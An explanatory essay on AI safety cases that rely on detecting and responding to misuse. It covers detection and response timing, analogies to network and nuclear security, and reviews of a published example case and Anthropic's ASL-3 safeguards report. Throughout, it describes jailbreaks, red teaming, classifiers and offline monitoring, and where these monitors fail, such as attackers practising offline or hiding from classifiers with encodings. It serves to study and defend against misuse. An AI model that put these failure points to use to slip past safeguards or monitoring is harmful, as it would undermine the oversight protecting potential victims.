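# Judging AI safety cases that rely on detecting misuse rather than preventing it

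## Safety cases and two ways of stopping misuse

A safety case lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely enough for a stated purpose in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the method entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, became interested around 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety frameworks. The practice is still new in AI, and in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

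A safety case can use a detect-and-respond argument, in which the developer concedes that some people trying to use an AI system to do harm will get past the safeguards, but argues that it will notice and stop them before the harm becomes unacceptable. Tests of the model alone cannot settle whether this argument holds, because much depends on how quickly the developer's staff and software recognise an attacker and how long the attacker needs to cause that harm.

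### From claim to evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an argument, the evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome. A developer that writes "we tested the model with the best available methods" has described a process, which doesn't show whether the system is safe enough. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. A case for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can read logs and close accounts, would not apply to a copy that anyone can download.

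Here is a small example, loosely adapted from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*:

- Claim: releasing this assistant does not raise the expected harm from amateur-written computer viruses above the developer's threshold.
- Sub-claim: getting around the safeguards costs an amateur more time than the assistant's help would save.
- Evidence: paid testers spent several weeks trying to extract a set of harmful answers and obtained very few.

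The test result alone does not establish the sub-claim. A reader also needs reasons to think that the testers asked for the kind of help a real virus-writer would want, that they were at least as capable and motivated as the people they stood in for, and that the safeguards in the test were no stronger than those in the released product. Clymer and colleagues list each of these as a numbered sub-claim, and any of them could be false even if the test result is correct.

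Feakins and colleagues, who come from conventional safety engineering, think AI safety cases often neglect this connecting work. They point to a published framework that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect the two. They also object that AI developers tend to make a safety case only at release, whereas engineers in other fields maintain one from early design until the system goes out of service. This objection is especially serious for cases that rely on detection. If a monitoring team shrinks or a company changes how long it keeps its logs, the argument can fail even though the model hasn't changed since it passed its tests.

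### Misuse, and what the AI system adds

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from misalignment, in which the AI system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent. The distinction matters in practice because a human adversary can open a second account, buy a trick from someone else or come back in a month.

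A threat model describes concretely how such a person could do serious damage, including who they are, what they want from the system and what they do with it afterwards. Clymer and colleagues' threat model concerns a "novice", someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice devotes more than two weeks to it. Without figures like these, nobody can say how long an attack takes, so a promise to interrupt it in time is meaningless. Many developers may lack such figures. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

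Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from the AI system, compared with other available means. If a library book gives the same help, the uplift is close to zero, even if the system's answer looks alarming. To calculate uplift, Clymer and colleagues estimate the risk in a world without the assistant and the risk with an assistant that has no safeguards. They lower the second figure according to how much time the safeguards add for an attacker, then subtract the first.

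The estimate depends on two curves. One relates the time a novice spends to the chance of success, and the other describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. In an invented example, a hundred novices would make an attempt, and without safeguards any of them could succeed in three weeks. Ninety would give up after four weeks, and ten would persist for a year. If safeguards raise the time required to six weeks, the ninety give up before they succeed. The ten who remain are the most determined, and any later detection effort has to catch them.

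A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play or an encoding. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes the attack, which is the technique, from the hazard, which is the kind of harm. To measure a jailbreak, its testers give the system a harmful request plainly, then give it the same request in disguised form, and see how much worse the system behaves. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain. This matters a good deal for timing, because someone who has one doesn't need to search for a new trick for every question.

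Jailbreaks remain common enough that developers have to plan for them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that skilled attackers given ten tries got past safeguards about half the time, though success rates had been falling. Their figures come from developers' own reports on models released up to July 2025, so they are a poor guide to the exact rate today. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every context.

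A classifier is a model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. Many classifiers produce a probability of harm, and the developer chooses the cut-off at which the system acts. A lower cut-off catches more misuse but also flags more legitimate users, such as chemistry students.

### Three arguments for releasing a model

The simplest argument is inability, meaning that the model cannot do the dangerous thing and so cannot be misused for it. The evidence comes from dangerous capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks that stand in for the steps of a real attack. If the model does badly at them even without safeguards, the developer has little more to show. This argument is getting harder to make. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the protections on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out help with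 biological weapons. Clymer and colleagues assume that their imaginary assistant is dangerous without safeguards, so they cannot argue inability.

A developer in that position can argue that its safeguards block misuse. The evidence comes from a red team, people whom the developer pays or otherwise rewards for trying to defeat the safeguards. Real attackers may try harder than employees, so Shah and colleagues propose compensating by giving the red team full knowledge of the defences or by loosening the defences during the test. They acknowledge that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to connect that difficulty to the overall risk.

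In a detect-and-respond argument, the developer accepts that blocking will sometimes fail and some users will get harmful answers, but argues that it will find those users and stop them in time. Shah and colleagues name two types of safety case, inability and red-teamed, and do not list this argument as a separate type. They count monitoring among the defences that a red team tests. However, their definition of monitoring covers the whole argument, because it includes both detecting an attempt and responding so that the person cannot use any access gained to cause severe harm.

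Detect-and-respond claims should be treated separately because the same test result can mean different things for different claims. Suppose a red-teamer obtains a complete harmful answer. This refutes a claim that the safeguards block all such answers, but a detect-and-respond claim may still hold, depending on whether anybody noticed, when they noticed, and what a real attacker could have done by then.

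### One request on its way through the system

Suppose a user wants a program that will spread through a hospital's network and lock its files. Prevention means stopping the harmful output or action before the user gets it, and it can begin before the user types anything. The developer may restrict access by reserving its most capable model for vetted customers or by requiring proof of identity to open an account.

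If the user does get in and sends the request, an input classifier scores it. The system that Clymer and colleagues describe immediately rejects and logs a request scored as harmful. A request that passes goes to the model, whose training should lead it to refuse. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier examines the request and the answer together and can still block the answer.

These layers can differ greatly in strength without any outward sign. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of an early variant of OpenAI's model. With the system-level classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused requests on a biology benchmark about evading screening. Variants with the full production safeguards refused every time. The classifiers provided nearly all the protection, and a tester who had seen only the finished product could not have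 known this. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task even without the classifiers.

Suppose that every layer fails and the user receives the code. From this point on, only detection can help. The developer may run offline monitoring, which is the analysis of stored conversations after the user has received the answers. Its advantage is that it can take in more than one message at a time. A user might ask on Monday how file encryption works, on Tuesday how programs copy themselves between machines, and on Wednesday which backup products hospitals buy, and each request on its own looks harmless. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a product for exactly this problem, which searches conversations in the customer's own cloud storage for patterns across requests and creates a record for the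 customer's security team. (Anthropic calls these records "Safety Cases", which has nothing to do with the sense of the term here.)

Developers can also detect misuse by reviewing accounts. Staff or software look at everything an account has done, often because earlier requests triggered a classifier. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and a human reviewer refers the worst cases to the authorities. Finally, the developer may learn of a problem from outside, such as when a researcher claims a cash reward for reporting a jailbreak, someone posts the jailbreak online, or the hospital calls the police.

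Prevention differs from detection in that the developer acts before the user gets what they came for rather than after. The same tool can do both. An input classifier prevents misuse when it blocks a request, and the log entry it leaves may help a reviewer detect the same user a week later. A ban comes too late for the answers the user already has but prevents further ones. AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, sometimes over days, so a developer who interrupts an automated break-in halfway can still prevent the rest of it. This isn't possible with a written recipe, because the user gets all of it at once.

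### How much rests on detection

Almost no developer relies on prevention alone or detection alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists both blocking safeguards and monitoring, and according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company says it now monitors most internal and external uses of its models. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research group GovAI, likewise groups monitoring with access control as measures that act at deployment. Published safety cases also combine prevention and detection. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of a case's conclusion would hold without detection than whether the case uses detection at all.

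One way to test whether a safety case relies on detection is to remove every sub-claim about detection and see whether the main claim still holds. Suppose a developer expects a thousand serious attempts at misuse a year and can tolerate one success (these numbers are also invented). If blocking stops 99.95 per cent of attempts, an average of 0.5 a year get through, and the main claim holds without detection. If blocking stops 99 per cent, an average of ten get through, and the developer must catch at least nine of them before they cause harm. A developer in either position could truthfully describe its approach as layered defence, but only the second depends on monitoring to stay within its limit.

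Those ten people beat the classifiers, so they are not a random sample of the thousand. Whatever method they used, such as an unusual encoding, may also hide their conversations from a similar classifier that runs afterwards. Bengio and colleagues say layering is appealing because when one safeguard fails, others may still succeed. This benefit shrinks if the layers tend to fail on the same people.

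Whether a safety case can rely on detection depends on four quantities. The first is time to detection, which runs from the first act of misuse until the developer recognises it as misuse. An alert counts as recognition only once someone has read it. If a user first asks for the virus on a Monday, software flags the conversation on Friday and an analyst reads the alert the following Tuesday, the time to detection is eight days. The second is response time, which runs from recognition until the misuse can no longer add to the harm.

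In network security, dwell time is the time an attacker operates before being detected. A safety case contains a forecast of much the same interval, the time to detection, while dwell times come from investigations of past attacks. They can therefore be used to check for optimistic forecasts, though they exclude attackers who were never found.

Each kind of harm has a point after which stopping the attacker no longer prevents it. That point is the deadline for stopping the attacker, and the time to irreversible harm is the time between the first act of misuse and that deadline. This time depends far more on the kind of harm than on the developer. The hospital may have weeks before the virus is finished, but only minutes once it starts to spread.

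False alarms limit how quickly a developer can respond to misuse. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate users or messages that a system wrongly flags, and precision is the share of alerts that are real misuse. Because legitimate users vastly outnumber attackers, a system can have a very low false-positive rate and still have such low precision that nearly all its alerts are mistaken. Someone has to read those alerts, which delays the review of the real attacker's conversation.

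## The timing claim the argument rests on

A detect-and-respond argument works against a particular attacker only if the developer stops that person before the harm becomes irreversible. Write D for the time to detection, R for the response time and H for the time to irreversible harm. The condition is then:

D + R < H

In the hospital example, D was eight days. Suppose the user can't finish the virus without the assistant, and shutting them out takes one more day, so D + R is nine days. That is soon enough if the user needs three weeks to finish, but too late if they need one week.

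A developer writing a safety case can't do this sum for a known person. It has to make a claim about attackers who haven't turned up yet, some of whom it will never notice. The claim therefore has to be a probability:

P(stopped in time) = P(detected) × P(D + R < H, given detection)

P(detected) covers all misuse the developer recognises, however late. The other factor is the share of that misuse the developer recognises and stops in time. A developer could detect 95 per cent of misuse and still stop none of it in time, for instance if it reviews its logs once a quarter and attackers need only a week.

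### Why a median cannot establish the claim

Network-security firms often summarise dwell times with a median, and a developer might do the same, but a median doesn't show how long the slower cases took. If the median time to detection is 14 days, half the detected cases took less than 14 days, while the other half could have taken 15 days or 300.

Two monitoring teams could each have a median detection time of 14 days and a response time of one day, yet stop different shares of attackers who need 30 days to cause harm. One team might find every attacker between day 12 and day 16, and so stop them all. The other might find half within 14 days and the rest after two months or more, and so stop only half. The median also excludes attackers the team never found, and it contains no information about H.

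To get a probability, the developer needs the whole distribution of detection times. The simplest one to work with is the exponential distribution, in which an attacker who is still undetected faces the same chance of discovery every day. With a median of 14 days, that chance is about 4.8 per cent a day. If the response always takes one day, the probability of stopping a detected attacker in time is:

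P(D + R < H) = 1 − 2^(−(H − 1)/14)

This comes to about 76 per cent when H is 30 days and about 9 per cent when H is 3 days, with the same staff, software and median. These figures also assume that the developer eventually detects every attacker. If it never notices one in five, they fall to about 61 and 8 per cent.

To stop 95 per cent of detected attackers, the developer would need a median detection time of just under a week when H is 30 days, and about 11 hours when H is 3 days. Faster response helps much less than faster detection, since even an instant response would raise the 76 per cent only to 77 and the 9 per cent to 14.

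These numbers are illustrative, and the assumption of a constant daily chance of detection could be wrong in either direction. Evidence against a careless user may accumulate, making detection more likely each day. But the users still undetected after the first week may be the ones who know how to hide, and their cases would then last longer than the exponential curve predicts.

H also varies between attackers, so its average can be as misleading as the median of D. Suppose half of the attackers need 3 days and half need 57. The average is still 30, but the developer now stops only about 52 per cent of those it detects, because it stops nearly all the slow ones and hardly any of the fast ones.

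### Harm at one moment and harm by the day

The condition D + R < H suits harm that happens at one moment, such as the release of a virus. Stopping the attacker even an hour after the release is too late to prevent the harm.

Much misuse, however, has no single deadline. Someone who uses an assistant to write scam messages takes a little money every day, and a developer who finds them on day 40 still protects the people they would have cheated on day 41. If the daily loss is steady, the expected loss from a scammer whom the developer eventually catches is the daily loss multiplied by the mean of D + R.

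In the exponential example, the median time to detection is 14 days, but a minority of slow cases raises the mean to about 20. A scammer who takes $1,000 a day would cost victims about $21,000 on average, including the day of response. The slowest tenth of cases would account for about a third of the total time scammers go undetected.

The tail of the distribution therefore affects the two kinds of harm differently. Suppose one attacker in twenty manages to hide for a year, while the rest follow the same curve as before. The median rises only from 14 days to about 15, but the mean nearly doubles, from 20 days to about 37, and so does the money lost to scammers. The chance of catching an attacker by a 30-day deadline drops only from 76 per cent to 72, since many of those who now hide for a year would have stayed hidden past the deadline anyway.

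A developer needs to state whether its detection figures are meant to limit gradual or sudden harm. Some attacks cause both. For example, an intruder in a hospital's network might copy patient records every night for a month and then lock every file within minutes.

### Protection time in network security

Security engineers were using this inequality long before AI developers had reason to. *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998) presented it to people who build and sell computer security. In a later article, Schwartau writes it as P > D + R, where P is protection time, or how long a barrier holds against an attacker. A bank can buy a vault with a known P, because engineers can measure how long a cutting torch takes to get through the door.

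Schwartau's main example is a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window. One blow of a hammer breaks the window, so the protection time, P, is zero. The alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers allow themselves two minutes before the police arrive. The inequality can't hold when P is zero, so Schwartau uses an exposure time instead, E = D + R, which here is 121 seconds. The owner then has to ask how much a robber can carry off in that time.

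Schwartau's steps (dialling, checking the call, dispatching a car, driving) add up to between two and five minutes. Two minutes is a cautious estimate for a robber, who wants to be gone before the earliest possible arrival, but an optimistic one for the shop. A developer estimating its own response time should use the slow end of the range.

Schwartau also treats P as zero for computer networks, on the grounds that nobody has measured how long their defences would hold. In his network example, software detects an intruder in ten seconds. Notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a keyboard takes five and fixing the problem takes two. Exposure is therefore 9 minutes 10 seconds, and nearly all of that is the time people take to respond. He adds that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday.

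His two formulas roughly match the two kinds of harm. The test P > D + R suits harm that happens at a single moment. Exposure time is more useful when losses build up over time, because an owner can put a price on each extra minute.

### The last alarm that still helps

People who guard nuclear sites developed the idea further, because an intruder there passes several sensors and some of them may go off too late. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, describes a method for calculating the probability that guards can respond in time to interrupt a particular sequence of actions. *EASI Model*, an appendix in Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook on physical protection, combines the probability of an alarm with the probability of a timely response given that alarm. The formula for misuse has the same two-part structure.

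Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training course, defines the critical detection point as the last sensor on an intruder's path where detection still gives the guards time to arrive before the intruder finishes. The probability of interruption is the chance of detecting the intruder at or before that point, so later detections do not count toward it.

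*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), an American military building standard, lists the obstacles on a sample route to a target, with a total delay of 8 minutes 39 seconds. For each obstacle, the time remaining below uses the midpoints of the standard's ranges and assumes that a sensor goes off as the intruder starts on that obstacle. The detection chances are invented.

| Sensor | Time the intruder still needs | Chance of detection |
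|---|---|---|
| Perimeter fence | 8 min 39 s | 50% |
| Building door | 7 min 30 s | 60% |
| Hardened inner door | 6 min | 80% |
| Motion sensor at the target | 3 min | 99% |

If the sensors work independently, at least one of them will detect the intruder 99.96 per cent of the time. If the guards take five minutes to arrive, the critical detection point is the inner door, and the probability of interruption is 96 per cent. That probability falls to 80 per cent if they take seven minutes and 50 per cent if they take eight. If they take nine, they never arrive in time, even though the sensors are just as likely to detect the intruder.

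A developer's overall detection rate can be misleading in the same way. Suppose an offline monitor almost always recognises a finished virus but rarely recognises the earlier questions that led to it. If the user can release the virus an hour after finishing it and the developer needs a day to respond, detections of the finished virus come after the critical detection point. The safety case should exclude them from the estimated probability of stopping the attack in time.

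In *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency tells operators to measure a site by its most vulnerable path, the one with the lowest probability of interruption. If that probability is too low, the design is inadequate, however well protected the other paths are. The reasoning carries over to AI misuse, since an attacker can choose a fast or quiet method. It is harder to apply there because an analyst can map every door, wall and duct in a building, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to misuse a general-purpose model.

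The Sandia course also warns about multiplying probabilities. To keep the exercises manageable, students multiply the chance of interrupting an intruder by a separately estimated chance of then defeating them, a method the slides label "now-discredited". The two figures may not describe the same attack. Similarly, if a developer measures its detection rate on clumsy attempts and its detection times on a handful of sophisticated ones, multiplying the two gives a number that is true of neither group.

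This modelling is sometimes unnecessary. The IAEA notes that a simple calculation may show that the guards cannot arrive in time, which makes further simulation pointless. The same is true for a developer who takes a day to respond to misuse that does its harm in an hour.

### Deadlines for detecting a diverted bomb's worth of material

The IAEA also inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. Here the attacker is a state, and H is something that physicists can estimate. The agency calls it conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into finished metal components for a bomb. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA gave these conversion times and the following goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion:

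| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of the same materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They apply to a state that has already built the necessary plants, rehearsed the process and made the rest of the bomb, and they exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. This approach is a good model for estimating H in an AI safety case, where a developer might otherwise assume that every attacker starts from nothing.

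The detection goals are harder to defend. The same glossary states that detection time should roughly match conversion time, but the goal for metal is one month, three to four times its conversion time of 7–10 days. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calls the one-month goal puzzling but finds the conversion time reasonable. He estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

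Suppose inspectors come every 30 days and always notice missing metal, and a state needs 10 days to convert it. If the state starts on a random day, there is a one in three chance that an inspection happens before it finishes. If it starts the day after a visit, it finishes before the next one.

Cochran also objects that even a detection time equal to the conversion time would leave no time for diplomatic pressure, and not enough for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council. Setting D equal to H means assuming that R is zero. The IAEA's 2022 glossary redefines detection time as an estimate of the time available for detection, for example from the diversion until the end of the path to a weapon. That example also uses all of H for detection.

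One defence of the looser goals is that the safeguards are also meant to deter. A government that expects exposure may decide not to try, even if the exposure would come too late to stop it. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported wide disagreement over how to define timeliness and how much of it inspectors need. An AI developer could likewise argue that the prospect of a police visit puts some users off. Garcia is sceptical about relying on deterrence because, as she told Purvis (2013) in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, some attackers are highly motivated or not making logical decisions. Deterrence lowers the number of attempts but doesn't help the developer stop those that still happen, so a safety case should argue for it separately.

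The AI misuse case by Clymer and colleagues also uses a one-month period, which is how long the developer allows itself to correct the deployment after learning that risk is rising. They describe the figure as an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

### What is left when prevention fails

In each of these fields, something has to slow the attacker down while the defender reacts. A nuclear site has walls and locked doors. Garcia told Purvis that if the police take 20 minutes to arrive, a shop needs more than 20 minutes of delay, and the owner has to build barriers that provide it. Once a user gets past an AI system's safeguards, there may be no such barrier left. In that case, the only protection time is the time the attacker needs for the remaining work, such as testing the virus, finding a way into the hospital's network and avoiding its administrators.

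The developer controls very little of this work, and a more capable assistant does more of it. Suppose a novice would need 60 days to carry out an attack with only slight help from an AI system. With the exponential detection times used earlier, the developer would stop about 95 per cent of the novices it detects. If a better model cuts the work to 20 days, that figure falls to 61 per cent, and at 5 days it falls to 18 per cent, even though the monitoring team performs as well as before. The time savings that make up much of the model's uplift also reduce the time the developer has to stop the attack, so a detection argument that held for one model may fail for its successor.

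Safeguards that eventually fail can still give the developer time to respond, provided the developer can see the attacker working on them. A user who spends ten days trying different jailbreaks on the live system leaves ten days of rejected requests in the logs. But if the attacker spends those ten days practising on a downloaded model, or buys a universal jailbreak, the developer sees nothing until the first successful request. Garcia's principle that "delay without detection is not effective" applies in these cases. If a red team takes ten days to break the safeguards, those days count towards H only if a real attacker would have to spend them where the developer is watching.

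Work that the attacker does after leaving the system also gives less protection than it seems to. Someone who has copied a complete set of instructions may still need a month to follow them, and that month counts towards H. But closing their account no longer stops them, so R lasts until someone, probably the police, finds the person and intervenes. A developer that sets R to the time it takes to ban an account is using the wrong number.

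## How published AI safety cases use detection

Besides banning accounts to stop individual people, AI developers look for holes in their own safeguards and fix them. For example, if a researcher reports a jailbreak that works on any question about computer viruses, the developer can retrain its classifiers to block the jailbreak without learning who else has used it.

Patching a jailbreak protects against everyone who would have used it later, including people the developer would never have identified, but it can't recover answers someone has already copied. Stopping a person ends their project whichever jailbreak they used, but others can still use that jailbreak.

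A jailbreak can be usable for much longer than the developer takes to patch it. Suppose a jailbreak starts working on 1 March, a researcher reports it on 11 March and the developer blocks it on 14 March. The developer patched it in three days, but it worked for 13. A user who found it on 2 March had 12 days of help, and the patch stops that user only if they still needed more. A developer that records only its patching time doesn't know how long such users had access to the jailbreak.

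Two detailed safety cases appeared in May 2025, one by Clymer and colleagues for an imaginary developer and one by Anthropic for its own models. Both rely mainly on fixing weaknesses in safeguards after they are found.

### A month to correct the deployment

Clymer and colleagues arrange their claims as a tree. In shortened form:

- C0: The assistant does not raise the risk of a class of harms above a threshold.
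  - C1: It could do so only by helping novices along one particular pathway.
  - C2: Risk along that pathway stays below the threshold if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies.
    - C2.1: The developer corrects the deployment within one month of seeing risk rise towards the threshold.
    - C2.2: The developer's evaluations do not underestimate the risk one month ahead.
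    - C2.3: The resulting estimate is below the threshold.
  - C3: The developer keeps the safeguards in place and effective for as long as people can use the assistant.

The promise to respond is in C2.1. Clymer and colleagues list more than a dozen pieces of evidence under C2.2, including how the developer recruits and pays its red team. Under C2.1 they list one, a reference to the developer's own policies. Those policies are evidence of what the developer intends, but a reader also needs evidence that the developer can keep to the schedule. In a footnote, they recommend practising the response in drills before release, and the results of those drills would be much better evidence for C2.1.

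Under the policies, the developer tests the safeguards before release. After release, its testers keep looking for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets. The developer updates its models every 24 hours with newly found jailbreaks and fixes a dangerous deployment within a month, so the one-month limit applies to vulnerabilities that the daily updates fail to fix. If nothing else works, the developer restricts access to the assistant.

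The imaginary developer also bans people, but Clymer and colleagues count a ban only as a delay. During the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, and the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A separate red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

### The uplift equations

That delay enters the calculation of uplift. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts a year and *L* the expected damage from a successful one. Let f(t) be the distribution of how long novices are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The risk without any AI assistant, the risk with the safeguarded assistant, and the uplift are then:

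R_none = a × L × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × L × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

The integrals average the chance of success over novices with different amounts of patience.

The paper's first equation mistakenly uses p_pre, the success curve for an assistant with no safeguards, in place of p_none. The paper defines p_none just above, so the intended formula is clear, but anyone who copies the printed one will get a badly wrong answer. Suppose the expected damage is $1 million a year without AI, $10 million with an unprotected assistant and $3 million with a protected one. The uplift is $2 million, but the printed formula gives minus $7 million. Since safeguards in this model can only slow a novice down, the printed formula never gives a positive number, and every assistant would pass.

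A fourth equation connects the safeguards to the success curve:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests a novice has had answered, Q is the number they would make per day with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the total time spent getting those r requests past the safeguards. If Q is 5, a novice would need 20 days for 100 requests without safeguards. If the safeguards add 30 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 50 that they would otherwise have had on day 20.

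Bans lengthen E(r). A user who loses three accounts and needs two days to replace each one is delayed by six days. The equations leave out the possibility that a ban or a police report ends an attempt altogether, so the estimate is cautious and the conclusion doesn't depend on catching anyone in time.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that no novice succeeds in less than two weeks. Another is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.

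### Three months from collapse to threshold

Whether a month is short enough depends on how fast risk rises once the safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues estimate this by simulation. Simulated novices begin their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely. They run the simulation many times and record how the rate of successful attempts changes. With their example settings, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so they conclude that one month is short enough.

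This is the timing condition, D + R < H, applied to a population of attackers. H is three months and R is at most one, which leaves two months for the developer to notice that the safeguards have failed. That seems like ample time to notice a jailbreak circulating on social media. A small group that keeps its method secret might well go undetected for longer, although it would add less to the total risk than the public collapse in the simulation.

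The first success can also come before risk crosses the threshold. A novice who needs three weeks of unrestricted help could finish within the month the developer allows itself. The safety case permits this because its top claim concerns expected harm. The three months therefore depend on how far below the threshold the developer starts. If risk rose at a constant rate from half the threshold to the full threshold in three months, a developer that started at five-sixths of the threshold would have only one month.

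The simulation rests on three assumptions of its own:

- An assistant whose safeguards have failed behaves like one that never had any.
- How fast a user's chance of success grows depends only on the chance they have already reached and on the assistant available to them.
- The jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start.

The first assumption is cautious, since many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. The second covers people who are halfway through an attempt when the safeguards fail. It would be too optimistic if months of slow work had given them practical skills that let them use the model's help faster than a beginner could. The third seems the most doubtful. News of a working jailbreak might attract people who would otherwise not have tried, and in this risk model, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk.

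Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days. They mostly consider projects that require days or weeks of interaction with the assistant, and leave faster harms as an open question.

### Anthropic's case for its own models

Anthropic made a similar argument in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had committed to showing that it would find and fix jailbreaks "promptly enough" to keep the model from meaningfully increasing an attacker's abilities.

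Anthropic aimed to place significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, it set no numerical threshold, because it judged that nobody could yet put a well-founded number on the risk. It assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and provisionally left out threats that require only a short interaction.

Anthropic used its detection measures mostly to find weaknesses in its safeguards. It paid outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. Offline monitoring could in principle identify a person misusing the model, but Anthropic described its purpose here as spotting jailbreaks in use and measuring how often people discover them. After finding a jailbreak, Anthropic could often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days, though fixing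 a more fundamental weakness might take weeks or months.

Anthropic supported the shorter figure with an experiment based on *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues. In the paper's method, a language model writes many variations on a few reported jailbreaks, and a classifier is trained on them. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours, though deploying it could take days.

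Splitting the prompts by date was sensible, because a defender has to use past attacks to stop future ones. But both halves came from one exercise, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than attacks from outside the exercise would. The percentages are also per prompt, and an attacker can send as many prompts as they like. If each attempt succeeded independently, an attacker would need about 6 tries for an even chance of one success at the old rate and about 130 at the new one. That is a large improvement, especially if someone is reading the logs. A patient attacker could still make that many attempts, though one success is far less than a universal jailbreak.

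After the patch, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5 per cent of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9 per cent. Ordinary users seldom ask such questions, but biologists do, and weekly patches could make the model steadily less useful to them. Anthropic thought it could probably reverse the increase by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data.

The experiment starts from jailbreaks that Anthropic already has, so it supports a claim about response time but doesn't measure how long a jailbreak might be in use before anyone reports it.

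### One day in five to ten

Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that still allows 6 to 12 days of access.

Whether this is a small amount depends on how an attacker uses the help. An attacker who can save up questions and ask them all at once may need only one open day, and a 60-day project would almost certainly include one. If each question depends on the result of the previous step, the attacker has to keep waiting for the next open day. When four closed days follow each open one, the wait for a question that comes up at a random time is 1.6 days on average. With nine closed days, it is about four. A dozen such questions would stretch the project from 60 days to somewhere between 80 and 110. The delay gives the developer more time to find the attacker, but it doesn't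 stop the project.

Anthropic's red-teaming results give some reason to doubt that one open day would be enough for an attacker. In a public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four answered all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Testers who already had seven answers still spent at least three more hours on the last. At three hours each, three dozen questions would take 108 hours. The testers also had a grader to tell them whether an answer was good enough, and a real attacker would not. However, Anthropic acknowledged that its production classifiers were smaller than the ones in the challenge and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests, so they might be easier to beat.

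The forecast also does not specify how the days are distributed. If every jailbreak lasts one day, a new one can appear every 5 to 10 days. If each takes 10 days to fix, the same forecast allows only one every 50 to 100 days, but each gives an attacker 10 days in a row. An attacker who needs a long conversation would much prefer the second pattern, even though the average is the same.

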